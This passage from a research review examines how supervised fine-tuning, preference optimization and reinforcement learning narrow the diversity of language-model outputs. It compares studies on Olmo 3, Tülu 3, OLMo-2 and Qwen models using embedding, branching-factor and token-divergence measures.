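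Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual answer, so DPO changes the model little. That explanation is doubtful for Olmo 3, because other models wrote the answers in its preference data, so a narrow checkpoint does not make them more alike. The two series also used different preference data. Instruct's data had longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, which could account for some of the gap.

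The averages hide large differences between tasks. On grade-school mathematics problems, Instruct's DPO stage restored 21% of the base model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. On a task that required predicting what a program does, DPO removed 63%. A developer who tested only one of these tasks would blame a different stage depending on which one they chose.

The RL-Zero result is the best evidence that reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model much. These runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective rewarded keeping alternatives. Two of the six models trained longer than the other four but kept about as much variety.

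But most of these models also improved little. The base model solved 56% of the grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61%, and the final Think model solved 93%. Training that hardly changes a model's answers will preserve their diversity. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions is more encouraging. Its score on a test of whether answers obey stated constraints rose from 45% to 60%, and its embedding diversity rose from 0.35 to 0.40.

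The 93% average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of general requests, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of the base model's diversity, while the other three lost almost none.

### Suppressing the written reasoning

The Think models might give similar answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer without reasoning first. They conclude that this did not restore diversity, and that training had therefore narrowed the answers themselves.

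The mathematics results support them. On the grade-school problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but embedding diversity stayed at 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the base model. Summarization is different, according to their own detailed results:

| Summarization task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
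| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Suppressing the reasoning restored more than four fifths of the lost diversity for Reddit posts and about two thirds for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also became worse. For the news articles, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 50% of the time, down from 98%. The model had rarely, if ever, answered without reasoning in training, so the extra variety may be mostly erratic answers.

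Written reasoning therefore doesn't explain the narrowness on most tasks, but it may contribute on summarization. The test covers only the effect of reasoning while the model generates its answers, so training on reasoning examples could still have narrowed the model.

### Branching factors for stories

Yang and colleagues compared the same stages by token rather than by whole answer. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, on stories that continued 11 plots. In OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In OLMo-2 13B, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% against 14.9%.

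They also tested checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open post-training project. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. From the SFT checkpoint, DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) each lowered it further to about 2.17. SFT caused about 87% of the total fall in entropy per token, which is the logarithm of the branching factor.

A third method, iterative DPO, avoided part of the further narrowing. It repeatedly collects new preference pairs from the current model's answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this exposes the model to answers that a fixed dataset would miss. But fresh answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because PPO also trains on the current model's answers and narrowed the distribution as much as ordinary DPO did.

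The OLMo-2 results cover only 11 plots and one model of each size, which is not enough to establish that SFT matters more in small models and DPO in large ones. Story length could also affect the results. The branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, even in base models, so a stage that makes stories longer can lower the average branching factor without narrowing the choices at any particular step. Longer stories can also have more variety overall despite having fewer choices per token. For example, a 100-token story with a branching factor of 2 has a total entropy of about 69 nats, while a 200-token story with a branching factor of 1.5 has about 81.

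### One hundred open-ended requests

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared the tuned checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers to each. When asked for a metaphor about time, all four models compared it to a river after every stage in the sample answers that the paper prints. The table converts the average cosine similarities they report into embedding diversity:

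| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

DPO removed about a third of the diversity remaining after SFT in both Tülu 3 models, compared with about 15% in the small Olmo 3 model and 13% in the large one. RLVR changed little in any of the four models. Fortier and colleagues emphasize that answers were already similar after SFT and describe the later changes as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but understates the loss in Tülu 3.

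This comparison has no base model, because a base model needs a different kind of prompt to produce usable answers. The comparison therefore can't show how much diversity SFT removed. High similarity after SFT is by itself weak evidence of lost diversity, since answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Fortier and colleagues also used requests that earlier researchers had found to produce similar answers.

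They also found that, although DPO and RLVR made answers more alike, mostly the same requests had the most similar answers at every stage. They ranked the 100 requests by answer similarity before and after each later stage. The correlations between these rankings were between 0.870 and 0.994, where 1 means an identical order.

Fortier and colleagues suspect that the pattern begins in pretraining, and they test this separately with metaphors. The stable rankings alone don't establish it, because some requests allow less variety than others. A request for a sentence ending in "apple" restricts the answer more than a request for a story does, and it would probably rank near the top for any competent model.

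### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different measures and sampling settings, as well as different models:

| Models and task | What the researchers measured | Temperature and top-p | Stage with the largest narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, two games | Next-token probabilities | 1.0, no cutoff | SFT when hiding, DPO in rock paper scissors |
| Olmo 3, 15 tasks | Similarity of whole answers | 0.6 and 0.95 | SFT on the Think data |
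| OLMo-2 and RLHFlow, stories | Branching factor per token | 1.0 and 0.9 | SFT, except DPO in OLMo-2 13B |
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, 100 requests | Similarity of whole answers | 1.0 and 0.9 | DPO, with SFT's effect unknown |

Differences between tasks explain part of the disagreement. For the Instruct series of Olmo 3 7B, Karouzos and colleagues' averages imply that DPO removed 37% of the diversity left after SFT, more than twice the 15% implied by Fortier and colleagues' figures. But the largest losses came from tasks such as summarization and code prediction. On the four tasks most like Fortier and colleagues' open-ended requests, the loss ranged from 5% to 32%, so the two sets of results are compatible.

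Model size seems less important than the training recipe. In Fortier and colleagues' results, the two sizes of Tülu 3 lost almost the same fraction of their variety at the DPO stage, and so did the two sizes of Olmo 3, but the two families differed by a factor of two. One reason may be that Olmo 3 had less variety left after SFT. The reversal between the two OLMo-2 models could come from size, details of their training, or the small number of plots.

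Sampling settings can change the apparent size of each stage's effect. A temperature below 1, like the 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues used, exaggerates existing differences in probability. Suppose a base model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 50% each, and SFT changes them to 75% and 25%. At a temperature of 0.6, the split after SFT becomes 86% to 14%, while the base model's split stays even.

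Karouzos and colleagues also tested the base model at a temperature of 1.0 and a tighter top-p of 0.7. Its average embedding diversity was 0.368, compared with 0.323 at their usual settings. That difference is too small to explain a 62% loss. However, they did not repeat the test on the tuned models, so the shares of the loss they assign to SFT and DPO might differ at a higher temperature.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result. On story prompts, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a score for the number of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Think model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. Repetition within a story lowers the word-sequence score, so part of the increase may mean that the Think model repeats itself less.

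A branching factor can mislead in a similar way. A model that chooses evenly between two synonyms at every step has a branching factor of 2, although all its answers mean the same thing. If SFT removed only that choice of wording, the branching factor would fall sharply and embedding diversity would hardly change. The large effect of SFT on RLHFlow's branching factor is therefore evidence about token choices, and we can't infer from it that the model tells fewer different stories.

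None of these comparisons measures order calibration. The two games include only valid moves, and neither the branching factor nor embedding similarity can detect order faults. A stage could therefore create many order faults, or correct them while making the answers more alike, and these scores would not clearly show it. To detect such changes, researchers would have to compare the ranks of the same labelled tokens at every checkpoint, including the base model.

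## How much of the narrowing removes bad answers

A model that makes many different mistakes scores high on embedding diversity, so a fall in that score can be an improvement. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared programs written by three versions of Llama 3.1. The 8B base model's programs had the highest embedding diversity, although very few of them ran.

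Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem sixteen times. Before training, four answers solve it with algebra, four solve it with a diagram, and eight are wrong, each in a different way. The effective number of distinct answers, which is the exponential of their entropy, is 8. After training, eight answers solve it with algebra and eight with a diagram, so the effective number falls to 2, a loss of 75%. Among the correct answers alone, it is 2 both before and after, so training removed only errors.

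Now suppose that after training fourteen answers use algebra and two use a diagram. The effective number falls from 8 to 1.46 overall, and from 2 to 1.46 among correct answers. The fall among correct answers is only 8% of the overall fall, yet diagrams drop from half of the correct answers to an eighth. A small percentage can hide a large loss of good alternatives when the original errors were very varied.

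### Correct answers in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues made this split for Olmo 3 on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed embedding diversity for all 16 answers to each prompt, and then for the correct answers alone on prompts with at least two. The share of the narrowing that persists among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}(\text{base}) - D_{\text{correct}}(\text{tuned})}{D_{\text{all}}(\text{base}) - D_{\text{all}}(\text{tuned})}$$

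They report a share of 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey stated constraints, and 57% to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems. For short Python problems, they report 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The last column of this table applies the formula to their average scores for the base model and the final Instruct model:

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share that persists |
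|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The averages roughly agree with the reported shares except on MBPP, where they give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The reported 38% equals 100% minus 62%, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. If so, most of the narrowing on five of the six tasks affected correct answers.

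The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct answers is based on at most 23 problems, while Instruct solved 98% at least once. The problems a weak model can solve are probably the simplest, which leave less room for different solutions. That would make the base model's correct answers look too uniform and the loss of diversity look too small.

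Embeddings may also miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues parsed each correct program into a tree of operations and measured how little the trees overlapped. On MBPP, this structural diversity fell from 0.927 in the base model to 0.693 in Instruct and 0.590 in Think. On HumanEval, the base model scored 0.590, Instruct 0.593 and Think 0.531. The paper compares Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with a score of 0.89 on MBPP, which makes the loss on HumanEval look much larger than the actual drop of 0.059 from the base model.

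### Which stages narrowed the correct answers

The same data can be arranged by training stage. This table gives the embedding diversity of correct answers on the five tasks where the base model solved enough problems:

| Checkpoint | Grade-school | Algebra | Geometry | IFEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.196 |
| Think after SFT | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.058 |
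| Think after DPO | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.159 | 0.067 |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.171 | 0.098 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.059 |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.058 |

Even among correct answers, SFT in the Think series removed between 45% and 70% of the diversity on every task, and the later stages changed little.

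In the Instruct series, DPO reduced diversity among correct answers by about 40% in both algebra and geometry, while accuracy fell from 56% to 51% in algebra and from 26% to 23% in geometry. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by about 20 points on each, with only small changes in diversity. On grade-school problems, by contrast, DPO made the correct answers more varied, and reinforcement learning cut their diversity by 46% while raising accuracy by about three points. So no single stage caused all the harmful narrowing.

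Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think keeps more variety among its correct answers than Instruct, despite collapsing more overall. At the final checkpoints, Think's correct answers are more varied on four of the five tasks in the table, but the difference is very small on three of them, and Instruct's are more varied on grade-school mathematics. Think's correct programs are also less varied in structure than Instruct's. After SFT, Think had collapsed more than Instruct, but Instruct's correct answers were then more varied on four of the five tasks. By the final checkpoints, Think had kept slightly more of the base model's overall diversity than Instruct.

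Training can also remove correct answers that the base model gives only occasionally. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model was right on 10% of first attempts and the final Think model on 9%. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct.

### Equal accuracy, different variety

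Comparing models with equal accuracy is another way to separate variety from errors. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied (0.119 against 0.055). Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. The RL-Zero model also solved 79% of the problems at least once, compared with 68% for Think.

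The larger gain from voting suggests that the RL-Zero model's final answers varied more between attempts, and its higher share of problems solved at least once supports this. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety among correct answers, but that can't be the direct cause, because all correct solutions to a problem end in the same answer and count as the same vote. Voting helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. A model that always solved the same 49% of problems and never solved the rest would gain nothing from voting.

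### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

A program can't check creative writing for correctness, so Karouzos and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare each tuned model's stories with the base model's. They also computed the Vendi score, which uses the similarities between the stories' embeddings to calculate an effective number of distinct stories. For 16 stories, the score ranges from 1, if all are identical, to 16, if every pair has zero similarity.

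| Checkpoint | Wins against base | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 |
| Think after SFT | 96.8% | 2.9 |
| Think, final | 97.3% | 2.6 |
| Instruct after SFT | 93.1% | 3.2 |
| Instruct, final | 97.3% | 2.6 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 49–55% | 6.7–7.0 |

The final models won more than 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of stories fell by more than 60%. Both changes happened mostly during SFT. The RL-Zero models kept the variety but wrote stories no better than the base model's.

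Some of the base model's variety may come from stories that wander off or break down, and losing those would do no harm. But the win rate can't measure what readers lose when plots repeat, because the judge compares individual stories. A model that wrote one excellent story 16 times could win every comparison. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows fiction through the same stages of post-training, argues that changes of theme, emotion and style belong to the task of writing fiction and are not noise to remove.

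### Counting distinct good answers

Shypula and colleagues measured variety and quality together and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that preference-tuned models are more diverse. They rewrote 108 competitive programming problems to describe only the form of the input, so a model could write any function that accepted that input. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt.

A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. Effective semantic diversity is the number of distinct valid behaviours divided by 32. If 20 programs are valid and show 8 distinct behaviours, the score is 8/32, or 0.25.

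Their comparison of SFT with later stages used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 is conventionally large. A negative number means that the later stage scored lower:

| Comparison | Validity | Distinct valid behaviours, all 32 programs | Diversity among valid programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.71 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning | 3.19 | 2.49 | −3.12 |

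The changes from SFT to DPO were not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning much more clearly increased the number of distinct working programs from the same number of attempts, even though the working programs duplicated each other more often. This result was consistent across nine paired comparisons, but they covered only three reinforcement learning models, all from the Tülu 3 family.

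This doesn't conflict with the decomposition for Olmo 3, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose that in 16 attempts, a base model produces four valid answers, all different, while a tuned model produces 16 valid answers of six kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more, but it gives the user six valid options instead of four. Shypula and colleagues' main score counts those options. Karouzos and colleagues' score for correct answers and the last column of the table above measure how much the valid answers differ from each other, and both show narrowing.

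Among valid programs, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models showed significantly less variety in behaviour than SFT models, but no significant difference in variety of vocabulary or structure. They also conclude that preference tuning reduces variety in form while preserving variety in content, but these results suggest the opposite. Much of the apparent loss of variety in form may have come from the models writing fewer broken programs.

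The advantage over SFT also did not carry over clearly to stories. These are the scores, out of 100, for Tülu 3 models and their base models on a plain request for a story:

| Stage | 8B, validity | 8B, effective diversity | 70B, validity | 70B, effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 9.9 | 56.1 | 18.0 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 19.8 | 68.3 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 88.8 | 18.1 | 90.2 | 17.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 19.0 | 92.0 | 16.0 |

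In the small model, SFT doubled effective diversity, and the later stages produced many more valid stories but no more variety. In the large model, the later stages reduced variety enough to outweigh their gain in validity, and the final model scored below the base model. The ranking of the stages changed with other prompt templates, so these figures don't establish a general one. They show that higher validity doesn't always compensate for narrowing.

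### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Researchers should compare the same prompts at every checkpoint to find out whether a stage reduced the variety of good answers. If they average over the problems each model solved, the base model's average will cover easier problems than its successors' averages. Including only problems that every checkpoint solved at least twice would avoid this, although it would leave out the hardest problems.

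The number of valid answers also has to match between models. Suppose two models are each equally likely to give any of the same four kinds of valid answer. Eight valid answers from the first will contain 3.6 kinds on average, or 45% of the number drawn, while sixteen from the second will contain 3.96 kinds, or 25%. The first model would look more diverse even though their distributions are the same. For this reason, Shypula and colleagues switched to the share of pairs that differ when they compared only valid programs. In this example, that share averages 75% for any number of answers.

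Prompt format can change a score as much as a training stage can. When Shypula and colleagues added two worked examples to the story request, the validity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct fell from 69% to 36%, and its effective diversity fell from 11.3 to 6.0. A base model may need examples that hurt its tuned version, so evaluators should test each checkpoint with several formats and use the same standard for a valid answer throughout.

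The best temperature for one checkpoint may be poor for another, so researchers should test each checkpoint at a range of temperatures and compare the diversity of valid answers where the checkpoints produce the same share of them. If the later checkpoint's valid answers are less varied at every share that both can reach, the training stage has removed valid alternatives as well as errors.

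## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

To find the tokens at which a training stage removed good alternatives, researchers run the base and tuned models on the same text and compare their next-token distributions at every position. Scores for whole answers can show that the model lost good alternatives, but not at which tokens. The text must be the same because separately written answers soon diverge, after which their positions no longer correspond.

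*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used a simple version of this method. Llama 2's 7B chat model answered 1,000 requests by greedy decoding, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked the chosen token at each position. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The paper calls the other 7.8% of positions shifted. Many of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while most of the factual words were already the base model's first choice. In two other models tuned only with SFT, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted.

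The paper concludes that alignment training is largely superficial, but its figures support a narrower claim. At each position, the base model is given everything the chat model has written so far, and an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" already sets the style of the answer. The high agreement therefore shows that the base model can continue the chat model's text much as the chat model does, but not that it would have written that text itself.

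The share of unchanged positions is also a poor measure of variety. Suppose a base model starts half its answers with one approach and half with another, and training changes the split to 99% and 1%. Only one position in each answer has changed, but the effective number of approaches has fallen from 2 to 1.06.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the distribution

Ranks don't reflect how much probability has moved. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured this with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

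$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. Meng and colleagues count a position as highly divergent above 0.1. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 72% and 28% and training swaps them, the divergence is 0.10. Swapping a 60/40 split gives only 0.02, although the most likely token changes in both cases.

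One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One version used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser limit on how far a round of updates can raise a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. The tuned models wrote 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Accuracy still rose from 8% to 45% with DAPO and to 26% with SimpleRL. Changes were similarly sparse on a set of science questions and in two other models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

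On average, the changes were largest at the start of an answer, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. The initial drop can be steep. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an average divergence on AIME problems of 0.60 at the first token, 0.07 over the next three and 0.02 in the interior of the answer. A value of 0.60 is close to the maximum, so the two models' distributions barely overlap at the first token. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found a similar pattern in preference optimization, with a DPO model differing most from its reference model in the early tokens. Because early tokens influence everything that follows, changes at a few positions can remove many possible answers.

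SimpleRL mostly changed predictions at positions where the base model was already uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some confident predictions. DAPO still seems to leave the model uncertain at most of the same positions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy before and after training. More than 86% of them were the same.

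Training that changes a model's token distributions at only a few positions doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, once with its usual limit on increases in a token's probability and once with a tighter one. With the tighter limit, the distributions changed at fewer positions, but the largest changes were bigger, and the model had lower entropy at the positions that changed.

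### Changes that the divergence score can miss

Meng and colleagues computed most of their divergences after applying top-p at 0.7, the same cutoff they used to generate the text. In the earlier five-answer example, A has a probability of 0.70, so this cutoff removes the other four. If training swapped the probabilities of C and X, it would repair the order fault, but the measured divergence would be zero. It would also be zero if training raised A to 0.99, which would make the shape fault much worse.

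They repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found almost no change at the vast majority of positions. This is good evidence against widespread sharpening, since raising A's probability to 0.99 would give a divergence of about 0.10 without the cutoff. It is weaker evidence about whether tokens changed rank, because swapping C and X would give a divergence of only 0.003. A valid token further down the list could fall thousands of places without visibly affecting the divergence.

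### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek R1. SFT changed many more positions than DAPO did, and divergence was higher throughout the answer. The new first choices also came more often from outside the base model's top three. At the positions that changed, the tuned model's entropy was much lower than the base model's. This may be partly because the text is unfamiliar to the base model, which makes the base model's predictions less certain.

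Longer training is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison using the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods, SFT changed the weights 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did in Qwen2.5-32B, and about seven times as much in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, matched the training questions too. They trained Qwen3-14B on one set of mathematics questions, either by SFT on correct answers from the larger Qwen3-32B or by GRPO with a reward for correct results. The table compares GRPO with the SFT version whose training answers came from Qwen3-32B's non-thinking mode:

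| Difference from the base model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in token rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence, mathematics problems | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence, instruction following | 0.283 | 0.019 |

A few extreme tokens can dominate the average change in rank. If one token in a hundred moved by 1,060 places and the others stayed put, the average would also be 10.6. Counting changed positions avoids this problem. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' categories and found that after SFT, the base model's top-ranked token was unchanged at 78.9% of positions, and 5.5% of positions counted as shifted. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%.

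Huan and colleagues found that training only on mathematics also changed token ranks in instruction following. In one example, a request for a resignation email, SFT had changed the rank of 158 tokens in the reply, including several uses of "Wait", while reinforcement learning had changed 14. The counts aren't adjusted for length, though, and the SFT model wrote out long reasoning before the email.

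These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss function, because SFT used answers written by other models while reinforcement learning used the model's own. Any model would have to change more to imitate unfamiliar text. To separate the effect of the loss function from that of the data source, researchers could run SFT on correct answers sampled from the base model.

### Which tokens become the first choice

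At the highly divergent positions, Meng and colleagues found that the tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, the first choice was the same in both models, and training had changed only the probabilities. For SimpleRL, the two models' lists of the *k* most likely tokens also had more than 80% of their tokens in common on average when *k* was at least 2. The overlap for DAPO was slightly lower.

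Tuning rarely made a token the first choice if it had a very low probability under the base model. Under DAPO, about 5% of the first choices at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and under SimpleRL almost none did. Since at most 17% of all positions changed noticeably under DAPO, such tokens made up less than 1% of the text. Meng and colleagues suggest that they may still matter for accuracy, because the stronger DAPO model produced more of them.

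All these figures come from text that the tuned models wrote, but the pattern also holds in text that base models wrote. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models answer mathematics problems and recorded which token the RLVR model would have preferred at each position. Across four pairs of models, the RLVR model's first choice differed from the base model's but was still in the base model's top five at 1% to 4% of positions. It was outside the top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. Where the first choice changed, the new token's average rank in the base model was between 2.1 and 2.4. The lowest possible average is 2, so training had usually promoted the base model's second choice.

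The changes also became more concentrated during training. Meng and colleagues ran successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers generated by the final version. Divergence from the base model grew steadily, but much faster at the positions that had changed most than elsewhere.

RLVR can also depart further from the base model's leading candidates. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that gives extra credit, within correct answers, to tokens that the model would have considered less likely if it had seen the solution. On 30 problems that the base model rarely solved, GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates at highly divergent positions, while the altered version kept only about half of the top 20. The altered version also promoted tokens with a base probability below one in a thousand to first place more than ten times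 as often as GRPO did.

Common forms of RLVR thus mostly redistribute probability among tokens that the base model already ranked near the top. This can create or repair an order fault among the first few tokens. It is unlikely to promote a low-ranked valid token like "Darth", which ranked 35,007th in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' story example, because GRPO reinforces only tokens that the model samples. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) found that training widened the gap between the top candidate and those below it, as one would expect from Sinha and colleagues' analysis. This would worsen a shape fault wherever several of those candidates are valid.

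The order of lower-ranked tokens can still change as a side effect. When Meng and colleagues used the tighter limit on probability increases, some of the tuned model's third-ranked tokens had ranked much lower in the base model. These tokens probably had little probability, because the first one or two tokens had most of it. Nobody labelled these tokens as valid or invalid, so the change could have improved the order or made it worse.

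### Swapping tokens between models

To test whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues let one model write an answer but had the other choose the next token wherever their divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of such interventions, the first model finished the answer alone. These are the results for the 2024 AIME, counting only interventions that actually changed the token:

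| Test | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's tokens in the base model's answers | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model's tokens in SimpleRL's answers | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's tokens in the base model's answers | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base model's tokens in DAPO's answers | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

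Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Inserting DAPO's tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly, so their position matters.

The full recovery follows partly from the method itself. With a threshold of zero, the second model would choose every token at which the two distributions differ, so the result would be equivalent to using that model alone. Akgül and colleagues used greedy decoding and replaced the base model's token wherever the RLVR model's first choice differed, which must reproduce the RLVR model's answer exactly. The informative finding in both studies is that so few replacements were enough.

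Most of the base model's tokens that led to wrong answers looked reasonable, and some seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. Many were probably valid, since a correct solution could still follow. RLVR favours tokens from which the model succeeds more often, which is different from ranking every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose a geometric approach to a problem is sound, but the model completes it correctly only one time in ten. Making the first token of that approach less likely raises accuracy but removes an alternative that a user might want.

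Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where many routes lead to the same answer. In story writing, different routes lead to different stories, so similar reranking could reduce variety more. Lin and colleagues studied general requests, but their rank counts cover only the token that the tuned model chose. Those counts would be the same even if training had moved a valid alternative from second place to two-hundredth. Lin and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the full distributions shrank as the answer went on, but an average divergence doesn't show which alternatives lost probability.

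## Experiments on whether fine-tuning creates or reveals narrowness

A tuned model usually gives fewer kinds of answer than its base model, but comparing the two doesn't show where the tuned model's most common answers came from. Fine-tuning may have made them common. Or the base model may already give them often in some contexts, and fine-tuning may only make the model respond as if it were usually in those contexts.

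The difference can be written down. A base model's answer depends on the kind of text that the prompt seems to begin, such as a poem, a forum post or a helpful reply. If *c* is the kind of text, *x* the prompt and *a* the answer, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

Fine-tuning only reveals a preference if it changes the first factor, how often the model writes each kind of text, so that nearly every answer is a helpful reply. It creates a preference if it changes the second factor, what the model writes within each kind. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 90% of its helpful replies and 10% of its poems, and answers a bare request with either equally often. The comparison then appears in half of its answers. Fine-tuning that turns every answer into a helpful reply raises this to 90% without changing what the model writes in either kind of text.

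If fine-tuning reveals preferences already in the base model, the tuned model's most common answer should appear even when the tuning data never contain it, and the right prompt should make it the base model's most common answer too. If fine-tuning creates the preferences, the tuned model's most common answers should follow the tuning data, even where the base model usually gave a different answer. In that case, better tuning data would be a much more promising remedy.

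### Teaching a format without the answers

Fortier and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no metaphors, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". They left out metaphors about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and images likely to influence those topics. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each test topic.

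The model favoured one image for four of the five topics, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. Changing the temperature or top-p altered the most common image in only one of 15 comparisons. Training on a less common sentence pattern, "Like [image], [topic] is", produced similar images, but their distribution was less concentrated.

The model can't have copied these favourites from metaphors in the tuning data, which is good evidence that fine-tuning reveals narrowness rather than creating it. But this doesn't show that the preferences came from human writing, because developers may put instructions and AI-written text into pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did with instructions in midtraining. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in the pretraining corpus could not by itself predict where answers would converge.

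### Adding one example

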